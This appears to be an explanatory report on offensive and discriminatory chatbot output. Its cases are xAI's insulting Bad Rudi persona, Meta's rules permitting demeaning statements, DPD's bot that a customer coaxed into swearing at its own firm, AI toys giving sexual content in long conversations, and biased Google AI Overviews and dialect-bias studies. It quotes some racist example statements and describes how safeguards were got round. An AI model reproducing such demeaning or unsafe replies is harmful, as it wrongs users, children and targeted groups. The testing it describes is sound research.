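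Bad Rudi's insults were personal. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk adjusts Grok’s AI panda after its foul-mouthed roasts* describes a user who asked "what's up". Bad Rudi answered "the sky" and implied that she lived in her mother's basement. When she said she was a girl, it replied that her gender was "just another excuse for you to cry".

xAI's instructions to the model are only partly known. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website later exposed the system prompts for several other personas. In the prompt for a conspiracy theorist, xAI told the model that it spends a lot of time on 4chan and says "extremely crazy things". xAI also told it to "keep the human engaged" with follow-up questions. The company had blamed a very similar instruction for Grok's posts in July.

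The most detailed description of Bad Rudi is *Rudi*, a profile on TechDevNotes, a site independent of xAI. It calls the character a "foul-mouthed swearing machine" and an "equal-opportunity offender" who insults people's appearance but is loyal to the user underneath. The profile gives no source for this wording. If the wording reflects the prompt, xAI asked for insults against everybody rather than any particular group.

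There is a little evidence that the persona stayed within those bounds. NBC News got Bad Rudi to suggest overthrowing the Pope and stealing a yacht, but both companions seemed to disapprove of the Nazis, according to The Independent's *Musk's AI company testing two 'companions'*. A few conversations prove little, but these are consistent with megasilverfist's experiment, in which training a model to swear changed its tone far more than its values.

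Reports at the launch disagreed about who could use the companions. Euronews (2025) described them as a feature for premium users. MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s latest foray into AI is a girlfriend simulator* put the price at $40 a month, but added that journalists at The Verge had used both characters on the free plan. The Independent reported that any Grok user could turn them on in the settings. The panda was family-friendly by default, and users had to select the insulting version separately. TechDevNotes reported that by late August everyone with the iPhone app could exchange text messages with it. The site also lists a telephone number for Bad Rudi, which people could presumably call without changing any settings.

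Grok was open to users aged 13 and over, but those under 18 needed a parent's permission. One user found that "kids mode" made the panda much milder but left Ani available. By January 2026, accounts registered to under-18s could reach only Good Rudi, the storytelling version. *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found this restriction easy to get around. Grok's website did not ask users' ages, and the app accepted whatever age they typed.

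Common Sense Media reports that Good Rudi began to reply in the adult companions' voices and with sexual content during long conversations with testers using teenagers' accounts. In another test, it treated racist humour as amusing. A child who had never chosen an offensive character could therefore still get offensive replies. The tests don't establish how often this happened to real children.

On the day of the launch, after users had widely shared the insults, Musk wrote that he was tuning the panda to be "less scary and more funny", and spelled its name Rudi because it was so rude. Console & PC Gaming quotes a fan who asked him not to weaken the character too much: "I like his sass!" xAI does not seem to have published what it changed, and Bad Rudi was still available to adults in January 2026.

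### Meta's written standards

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and set out what Meta's chatbots could say on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

Meta's internal rules, as quoted by PC Gamer, allowed chatbots to create "statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", which include race and religion. One example of an acceptable statement was "Black people are dumber than white people". The Decoder explains that such statements were allowed as long as they were not explicitly dehumanising. The rules also permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children, which drew most of the attention.

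The rule on race allowed a chatbot to claim that one race was less intelligent than another, provided that it didn't describe the people concerned as less than human. If Meta's raters scored answers by these standards, a reward model trained on their scores would probably not have learned to penalise racist arguments in measured language. It is not known whether Meta used the document this way, and Reuters did not report how often Meta's chatbots made such statements.

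Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Spokesperson Andy Stone admitted that enforcement had been unreliable. According to PC Gamer, Meta did not comment on the rule about demeaning statements.

Later that month, Meta restricted the topics its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, including self-harm and romance. These changes did not concern race, and The Decoder noted that Meta had not released a new version of the standards, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies. Horwitz and a colleague, Engen Tham, later won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* commends them for revealing the company's willingness to expose users to "scams and AI manipulation".

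### When offensiveness is a fault

An adult who turns on Bad Rudi has made a choice similar to paying to see a comedian who insults the audience. In a private chat, the person who hears the insults is the one who asked for them, and they can switch to the polite version or close the app. Removing the insults would deprive people who enjoy them, and it is hard to name anyone it would protect. Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika offers some support for this view, because it was controversial among users who had wanted the feature.

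This defence depends on the user having consented. Namvarpour and colleagues borrow a definition from feminist writing, in which consent must be voluntary, informed, specific, reversible and unburdensome. Bad Rudi met this standard fairly well at launch, at least for adults, who had to choose the character, had its name as a warning and could turn it off. Replika did badly because users who had asked for a friend got sexual messages, and some could not stop them by saying no. Others relied on the app to cope with anxiety, so leaving it would have been a burden.

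The requirement that consent be specific is harder for Bad Rudi to meet. A woman who wants a panda to swear at her has not necessarily agreed to hear contempt for women. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest letting users set limits at the start and giving them a safeword that always ends the behaviour. Users could rule out subjects without approving each joke, which would preserve the surprise that a defender might say comedy needs. Neither measure would spoil the character for someone who wanted no limits.

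Hardly anyone defends offering such a chatbot to children. xAI made the family-friendly panda the default, and its website warned that Grok was not "appropriate for all ages". People disagree about how much a company must do to keep children out. A company that justifies a product by the consent of adults needs to know that its users are adults, and it can't learn that by asking them to type in a birth date, since anyone can enter a false one. Makers of AI toys can't appeal to adult consent, because their users are children.

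Some critics also object to companions for adults. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that Grok's companion mode amplified the worst existing problems of emotional dependence. He was criticising the companions in general, not their insults, but dependence also weakens the argument that adult users consent to the insults, because a lonely user may put up with abuse from a character they have grown attached to. A company that trains its chatbot for longer conversations, as Chai did, would count it as a success if that user kept talking.

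Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A user who asks Meta's chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent cannot consent on behalf of Black people. The best argument for allowing such conversations is that the people they demean may never see them. Users may also have good reasons to ask for racist text, such as writing a bigoted character in a novel or giving students an argument to refute. A rule could allow those uses without generally permitting the assistant to make such claims. Bad Rudi's insults are also plainly a performance, whereas people consult an assistant for information and may believe what it tells them about race.

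Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would permit the passage on race and intelligence. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), she distinguishes between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing that material itself. Meta has long had to decide which racist posts to tolerate from its users, and tolerating one can protect that user's freedom to speak, but this reason does not apply to a sentence written by Meta's own chatbot.

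A toxicity classifier scores only a reply's wording, so it would probably rate Bad Rudi the worst of these products, even though Bad Rudi swears at people who chose it. To judge whether a reply is a fault, a tester also needs to know who received it, what that person had agreed to and whom the reply demeans.

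## A delivery firm's chatbot and an AI teddy bear: products built on another company's model

xAI uses its own model for Grok, on X and in Tesla cars, but most companies that offer a chatbot rent one from a specialist such as OpenAI. If the chatbot then offends someone, it is less obvious which company is at fault. In January 2024, a chatbot at the parcel firm DPD swore at a customer's request. In November 2025, testers reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear, had discussed sexual fetishes with them. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. DPD does not seem to have named its model, but a parcel firm is unlikely to have trained its own.

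### What the buyer gets

When a firm builds a product on another company's model, that model has already been post-trained for a general, mostly adult public. The firm adds a system prompt and any further checks on the replies.

The buyer also has to accept the model maker's usage rules. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, asked OpenAI about companies that put its models in toys. OpenAI cited policies that require these companies to "keep minors safe" and forbid them to expose minors to sexual or violent content. According to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the group's annual toy safety report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI also offers these companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues were unsure whether companies have to use the tools, or whether toy makers do.

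A model's developer cannot anticipate every product during post-training. A general assistant may reasonably swear when a user asks it to, or explain a sexual term to an adult. The same replies are wrong in a parcel firm's chatbot or a four-year-old's toy, and the company using the model in its product has to add the instructions and checks that prevent them.

### DPD's chatbot

Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel. DPD's chatbot could not find it, connect him to a person or give him the call centre's number. In an interview quoted by Barrhead News, he said he was so frustrated that he tried to find out what the chatbot could do.

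Beauchamp first asked the chatbot for a joke, according to Fortune (2024). The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* reports that he then asked for a haiku about "how useless DPD are". The chatbot's haiku began, "DPD is a useless chatbot that can't help you." When he asked for better delivery firms, it called DPD slow, unreliable and the worst in the world. He also told it to swear in future answers. It replied "F*** yeah!" and said it would be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing", according to TechInformed.

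Beauchamp posted screenshots on X on 18 January, and they got more than a million views. He wrote that the chatbot "swore at me", but in the reply that TechInformed quotes, it swore while cheerfully agreeing with him. He had asked for the swearing and the insults, and the insults were all about DPD.

DPD blamed an "error" after a system update and said it had immediately disabled the AI element, according to HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*. The rest of the chatbot stayed in use. DPD does not seem to have explained what the update changed. The update could have removed an instruction to discuss only parcels, switched off a filter or brought in a different model.

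A profanity filter would have blocked the swearing but not the haiku, which contained no swear words. To stop both, DPD needed to limit the chatbot to questions about deliveries. DPD could also have tested the updated chatbot with a few hostile requests before customers used it.

### How PIRG tested the toys

For the 2025 report, PIRG bought four AI toys. One, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough to test. The others were Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI. The researchers asked each of these three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

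| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and advertised age | $99, ages 3–12 | $199, ages 5–10 | $99, no age given |
| Language model | Unclear; Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among its service providers | Unclear | GPT-4o by default; owners can choose others |
| Dangerous objects | Refused most questions, but told testers where to find plastic bags | Refused most questions, but told testers where to find plastic bags and matches | Told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
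| Sex, drugs and violence, short conversations | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| The same topics, long conversations | Kept to its limits | Remembered too little for a long conversation | Discussed many sexual topics in detail |

Kumma often gave a warning along with the information. When asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and told the user to ask an adult for help. Its most detailed unsafe answer was a four-step description of how to light a match. Combs (2025) and other reporters mention these instructions alongside the bear's sexual conversations, but the two came from different models. GPT-4o produced the sexual conversations, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, produced the match instructions after the researchers had switched the bear to it.

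Miko 3's speech recognition also sometimes mistook the robot's name for "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game meant for people aged 17 and over. The robot then began to talk about the game, even with the user's age set to 5. A better system prompt about suitable topics might have stopped the robot from discussing the game, but it would not have corrected the recognition error.

The researchers describe the replies as a sample, because the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. They do not say how many questions they asked, so the tests show what the toys could say but not how often a child would hear it. All the testers were adults looking for faults. One of them brought up the word "kink", which Murray and colleagues accept a child is unlikely to do.

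PIRG's tests covered inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls. PIRG did not test whether the toys would insult a child or speak differently about different groups. Its questions about religion came closest to testing this. The toys mostly acknowledged a range of beliefs, and none of the published answers disparaged a faith.

### Why the long conversations went wrong

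A longer conversation is riskier even if the model behaves the same throughout, because each question is another chance for an unsuitable answer.

But Kumma's behaviour also got worse. When a researcher mentioned kink, the bear first gave a mild reply about communication, trust and consent. It then listed practices and asked which sounded most fun. In later conversations, it brought up explicit scenarios that the researchers had not mentioned.

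OpenAI had acknowledged the problem in August 2025. In a statement that Murray and colleagues quote, it said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The reason is probably that the bear's own replies about sex made further ones more likely, as happened with Grok's antisemitic replies in threads on X. A filter that checks replies one at a time may miss the early steps, because a few sentences about trust and consent contain nothing obscene.

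Miko 3 avoided this because it had a short memory. A researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue, but when he then asked it to name the colour, it could not. In another mode, it remembered a few prompts at a time. PIRG notes that a short memory may make the robot less engaging but also leaves fewer ways for unsuitable topics to come up. Curio's rocket had a longer memory but still kept to its limits. It would play at being a Norse warrior and talk about the glory of dying in battle, but it refused to let the player have imaginary weapons.

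### The bear's return

Within days of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models. According to 80 Level, OpenAI said its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer, and that "we monitor and enforce them". FoloToy paused sales of all its toys. Kumma was back on sale about a week later (Engadget, *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*). In a statement on its website, FoloToy said it had carried out a safety audit, strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system.

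Reports differ on which model the bear then used. The company's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", according to Gizmodo, and Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options for owners. But eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the website names Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy may have changed suppliers more than once, or offered several at once. If OpenAI did restore access, it does not seem to have explained what FoloToy had to do first.

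The repairs appear to have worked. When PIRG retested the bear in November 2026, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

### What the 2026 tests found

Kumma was one of seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests. Two others, a $120 panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters also became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three. The bunny had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025, and Alilo then promised a "rigorous and detailed review".

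NBC News tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which the seller advertised for "safe roleplay" from the age of three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that the toy described the killings and rapes of Rohingya people in Myanmar and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners. The quoted answers are neutral, like an encyclopedia entry, and an adult who asked a general assistant about these events would want much the same answer. This suggests that the maker put an assistant meant for adults into a toy without adapting it enough.

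None of these reports describes a toy that insulted a child or demeaned a group, but this is weak evidence that toys don't, because the testers were mainly looking for sexual content, dangerous advice and privacy problems. Tangermann mentions an earlier case of an AI toy repeating Chinese propaganda, which is a political slant but not necessarily discrimination. There seems to be no published test that compares toys' answers to the same request from children of different backgrounds.

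### Who could have prevented each failure

DPD was best placed to prevent its chatbot's replies. A model maker has no good reason to stop all its customers' chatbots from swearing on request or criticising a delivery firm, and Beauchamp could have got a similar haiku from a general assistant. The replies were a fault only because they appeared in DPD's customer service, where DPD controlled the instructions and checks. The harm was also small. An adult got what he asked for, and the firm was embarrassed. The service's failure to help him find his parcel or reach a person, which was his original complaint, was arguably more serious.

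Kumma's sexual conversations were worse because the product was a teddy bear. FoloToy could have given the bear a shorter memory, checked whole conversations for sexual content, or removed the option to switch models. It later got the bear to end such conversations, which is good evidence that it could have done so before the first sale. Curio's rocket is further evidence, since it apparently also used OpenAI's technology and kept to its limits, though Curio may have used a different model.

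OpenAI could also have acted earlier. FoloToy's use of GPT-4o in a teddy bear was public, and OpenAI already knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. It could have required toy makers to pass a test of long conversations before giving them access. Its monitoring either did not detect the problem or had not led to a suspension by the time PIRG published its findings. But the step-by-step answer about matches came from Mistral's model, so even a perfect check by OpenAI would not have made the whole product safe.

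### Who should answer for the output

The main argument for holding the product maker responsible is that it knows who the users are. It also chooses the model and can replace it. A rule aimed only at companies that rent out models might lead toy makers to download open-weight models instead, and then nobody outside the toy company could monitor the conversations or cut off access.

A toy maker cannot retrain another company's model and may not have the staff to test it properly. Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone. A few model makers supply many such companies, so a requirement on model makers could protect children from careless toy makers that no inspector has visited. R.J. Cross, the lead researcher on PIRG's 2026 tests, told Daily Voice that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe". OpenAI's position is especially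 awkward because it does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT but has let other companies put its models into toys for them.

The model maker's duty is therefore stronger for toys than for customer service. A model maker cannot review every delivery firm's prompt, and a poor one does little harm. But it can easily ask whether a customer makes products for small children, and refuse access until the customer shows that the safeguards keep working for an hour of use. The toy maker should still be responsible for what its toy says, because it decided to sell the toy.

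American law has not divided the responsibility in this way. Toys must pass independent tests for hazards such as lead and sharp edges, but in 2025 PIRG described AI toys as "practically unregulated". The Federal Trade Commission acted against the toy company Apitor that year, but over children's location data, not conversation. In September 2025 it also ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children, but this inquiry does not determine who is liable.

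More than 150 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November 2026 to demand that they stop selling AI toys (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*). By early December, Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, GoLabs, Alilo and other competitors of FoloToy, and it now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). eBay had not taken the same step. British officials were investigating a toy bunny that had given sexualised answers, and campaigners say the government has yet to use its powers (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*).

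Two states have gone further and passed temporary bans on some of the toys. California's four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year moratorium covers certain toys for children aged 12 and under and starts on 22 February 2027. According to Giella, both laws restrict toy makers and sellers, not the companies that supply the models. For customer-service chatbots, no rule or enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle who is responsible for offensive replies.

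## Unequal answers: Google's AI Overviews and tests that change only the group

Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that the summaries could treat being alone with someone as pleasant or dangerous, depending on where that person came from. Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the searches for an article on the news site Futurism, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. For "I'm alone with an African", the summary advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. The advice about being alone with an Indian was similar. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* that the summary for a Briton suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather.

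### What people tested and what Google changed

Other users varied the religion in the query. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), Bhaskar Mitra, who researches search systems, describes getting a warning for "am alone with a muslim" but not for the same phrase with "christian" or "hindu". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports that the summary also included advice to treat the Muslim with "standard human respect". When the query named an Israeli, the answer was that an Israeli is an individual like anyone else.

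On 23 August, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches, and *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) quotes the results. When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the AI Overview included advice to enjoy the Italian charm but to trust her intuition if she did not feel safe. For an Algerian, its second sentence gave the numbers for reaching the police by phone or text if she felt in danger. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the answer for a Haitian, also from outside the West, had no warning and stated that nationality made no difference.

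Google had already replied on X on 20 August, agreeing that the results "aren't what they should be" and saying it was working on improvements. It added that results varied a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". It also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to Drecksler. After Futurism contacted the company, results for English-language searches about nationalities became neutral, but a search about someone from the American city of Virginia Beach still produced the warning. By 26 August, HuffPost could no longer reproduce the unequal answers. Gemini, the Google model behind the summaries, now gave general replies or requests for more context.

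The correction did not cover every language. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that a Russian search about being alone with a Belarusian returned a summary mentioning friendliness, humour and ideas for spending time together. When the search was about an Avar, a member of a people from the North Caucasus, the summary advised going somewhere busy or seeking help. The answer about Uzbeks had changed in late September from warnings to praise of their hospitality. Life.ru receives money from the Russian government, so its account deserves some caution, but the pattern matches the English and French tests. Google may have been correcting the answers one group or one language at a time.

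Islam Channel reports that after the complaints, Google's summary described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy. The summary presumably drew on news coverage of the earlier answer, much as Grok 4 found the name "MechaHitler" in reports about Grok. If Google's summaries offer this reassurance only about Muslims, they still single Muslims out.

### Whether the system took the phrase for a call for help

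Someone who types "I'm alone with a..." into a search engine may be frightened. It makes sense for Google to err towards caution, because leaving out an emergency number could lead to a death, while including an unnecessary one does little harm. The Virginia Beach result supports this innocent explanation, because people from Virginia Beach are not an ethnic or religious group.

But a safety flag triggered only by the word "alone" would have gone off for everybody. Google's explanation accounts for why warnings appeared, but not for why Britons were offered tea.

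Chance could account for some of the differences. Mitra points out that results probably vary with the user, the place and the time, and that Google may choose at random among several possible answers. Suppose the warning appears in 30% of searches, whatever the group. One search for each group will then give different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42), and half of those differences will match what a suspicious user expected. People also share the pairs of screenshots that look worst. With 50 searches for each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 18 percentage points between the groups' warning rates.

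Another possibility is that the summaries repeated whatever was on the web. Remarks about British tea and Italian charm are common online. There was no such cliché about people from Virginia Beach, so the summary may have given the warning instead. Some of the unequal answers would then come from a lack of suitable pages rather than an assessment that anyone was dangerous. The result would still be discriminatory, because some groups got a compliment while others got a warning that mentioned the police. What people write about a nationality also depends on how they regard it.

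To tell these explanations apart, a tester would run each search many times in one place and one language, changing only the group. If the word "alone" is the only cause, warnings should be equally common for Britons, Algerians, plumbers and people from Virginia Beach. The tester would then change the phrase to "I'm having lunch with" and keep the groups. If the warnings disappeared for every group, that would confirm that "alone" triggers them. If the answers were still less friendly about Algerians than about Italians, that would be evidence of prejudice unrelated to emergencies.

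Saliou's test for the French news site Next comes close to this, because it included products that do not use Google's safety flag. Saliou tested Google's Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three were more favourable to Western nationalities than to several African ones. All three treated Roma people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude did not respond to the bare statement as Gemini did, so Saliou had to rephrase it as a question.

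A flag inside Google Search cannot explain the answers from ChatGPT and Claude. According to Life.ru, Google also acknowledges that language models can reproduce stereotypes from their training data, so both of its statements are probably true. The word "alone" made a warning possible, and the group named after it affected how likely the warning was.

### The paired test

The Algerian answer looks acceptable if one reads it alone. It tells people to call the police *if* they feel in danger, and it contains no insult. The Italian answer also mentions safety. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the two, which is what a paired test does: it sends the same request twice, changing only a sign of group membership. For the French searches, the quantity to measure is

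gap = P(police numbers | "alone with an Algerian") − P(police numbers | "alone with an Italian")

where P is the share of repeated searches that bring up the numbers. The idea behind the test is counterfactual fairness, one of four definitions of fairness in the survey *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023). It asks what the system would have answered if the person's gender, race or other sensitive attribute had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

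Most safeguards in a chatbot product cannot detect such a gap. Toxicity classifiers and output filters check one reply at a time. A reward model also scores one reply in one context, so its scores in post-training do not directly penalise a difference between two replies. A person rating the Algerian answer might even score it highly for caution. Post-training can therefore remove slurs, which look bad in any single reply, but leave unequal treatment in place.

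Some differences between answers are appropriate, as when a Muslim and a Christian each ask a chatbot which fasts they are expected to keep. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study described below, distinguishes general differences between answers from harmful ones, which lower the quality of an answer or perpetuate a harmful stereotype. Anyone running a paired test has to decide whether the group is relevant to the request. A stranger's nationality is almost no evidence of whether that person is dangerous, so it does not justify the Algerian answer.

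### Dialect as the only sign of race

A request can reveal someone's group without naming it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes the best-known test of this kind. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Each tweet had a translation into standard American English. In one, the writer was happy to wake from bad dreams because "they be feelin too real", and the translation has "they feel too real".

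The researchers inserted each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. For the matched tweets, an adjective's score is

score(x) = average of log[P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | its translation)]

A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. If the model consistently assigns "lazy" twice the probability after the AAE version, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Neither version mentions race, and both have the same meaning, so the difference must come from the dialect. Because Black and white users do not always write about the same things, the researchers also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

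They tested 12 versions of five models and also asked the models openly about African Americans. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives that each model linked most strongly to the group and to the dialect:

| Model | Asked openly about African Americans | Given only text in AAE |
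|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Psychologists have asked Americans to choose adjectives for ethnic groups in this way since 1933, when the top five for African Americans were lazy, ignorant, musical, religious and stupid. The adjectives the models associated with AAE were closest to the 1933 answers, but more negative. Their open descriptions of African Americans were closest to the 2012 answers.

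Hofmann and colleagues found that each of eight features of AAE, such as "finna" for "going to", triggered the stereotypes on its own, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. They also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and neither accounted for the effect, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the results.

The researchers then had the models match speakers to occupations. The models linked AAE least to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most to jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The strength of the link accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

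In hypothetical trials, the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models' output favored conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In cases where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the output favored death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. Those are relative increases of about 11% in convictions and 21% in death sentences.

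The researchers counted which of two outcomes the model assigned a higher probability, so these figures are not error rates for a chatbot in use. A small change in probability could reverse a nearly even verdict, and an assistant asked to sentence someone based on a tweet might refuse. Most of the results also came from older models without post-training on people's ratings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accounted for 12 of the 72 combinations of model version, text type and prompt in the murder experiment.

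### What post-training changed

To find out whether post-training helps, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor, which OpenAI had not trained on human ratings. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given only text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Difference between the two | 1.37 | 2.08 |

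The open descriptions improved a great deal, but the change in the hidden ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that training on human preferences makes the discrepancy worse refers to a wider gap between the two scores, not to greater prejudice against AAE. GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the human ratings.

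Size had a similar effect. Larger models processed AAE better and showed less prejudice when asked openly, but they showed more prejudice against people who wrote in the dialect.

The researchers think this happens because developers remove only the racism they know about. Developers filter openly racist pages from the training text and train models on examples in which people gave racist answers low ratings. The common sets of rated examples contain nothing that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so raters never see the difference and can't correct it.

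The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so its scores should not be applied to current products. Newer research still finds dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that models change AAE into standard English without telling the user, and proposes steering their internal activity as a remedy. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a message to a friend could get a polite reply in which their dialect has been corrected as if it were a mistake.

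*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model directly compares two versions of a text in different dialects, even though they mean the same thing. This matters for any product that ranks people against each other, such as a program that sorts job applications. Hofmann and colleagues gave their models one text at a time, so their method could understate the bias in such a product.

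Post-training may add to the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which found biases against African American language in reward models. If a reward model gives this language lower scores, training on those scores makes the assistant less likely to use it, even for a user who prefers it.

### Changing only the user's name

Hofmann and colleagues studied what models infer about a person from that person's words. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) is about fairness to the user, on the grounds that people more often ask a chatbot to write their own CV than to screen other people's. ChatGPT's memory feature can store a user's first name, and the chatbot Pi prompts users for theirs. A first name often suggests a gender, and sometimes a race or ethnicity.

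OpenAI took real requests to ChatGPT, changed only the user's name and compared the answers. A second language model did most of the comparing so that people did not have to read private conversations. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall. With older models, the rate reached about 1% on some tasks. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended writing, such as stories, than in tasks with a definite answer. OpenAI points out that a bias too slight for any one person to notice can still reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users.

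OpenAI's low rate and Hofmann's large gaps can both be right, because the user's name is irrelevant to most requests. A request to fix a spreadsheet, for example, is unlikely to elicit a stereotype about women. Suppose that a stereotype could plausibly arise in 2% of requests, and that a harmful one appears in 5% of those. The overall rate would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The same model would look nearly faultless in a sample of ordinary use but quite biased in a test that asked only for judgements about people. Hofmann's trials asked only for such judgements and gave the models nothing but dialect to base them on.

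OpenAI counted finished answers in which a judge saw a harmful stereotype, while Hofmann and colleagues measured shifts in the probabilities of single words, which may never show in a finished answer. OpenAI's test also can't detect prejudice against a dialect, because it changes only the name. If a user writes in AAE, both versions of the request are in AAE, so any prejudice against the dialect affects both answers equally.

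OpenAI's use of a second language model as the judge is a weakness, because a model trained on similar text may share a stereotype and fail to flag it. But the result is still good evidence that ChatGPT rarely gave people noticeably worse or more stereotyped answers because of their first names. It does not show that the model would be fair if an employer used it to choose between applicants.

### Biographies for Jewish and non-Jewish names

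*From Myth to Model*, a study by Israeli researchers Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead in *American Psychologist*, also used names to study how models portray Jews. Jeffay (2026) describes the method in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo list 126 typically Jewish names, such as Ethan Katz, and 126 non-Jewish names, such as Tyler Johnson. The model then wrote a 100-word biography for each name, covering good and bad traits, home and occupation. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, and a different model rated the characters.

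The characters who had started with Jewish names came out as more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, but less warm, less likeable and less concerned with their community. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that DeepSeek-V3, from China, and Mistral, from France, produced the same pattern. When the researchers asked for fictional characters who matched the two profiles, the models' choices included Sherlock Holmes, Michael Corleone and Hannibal Lecter for the Jewish profile, and Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson for the other.

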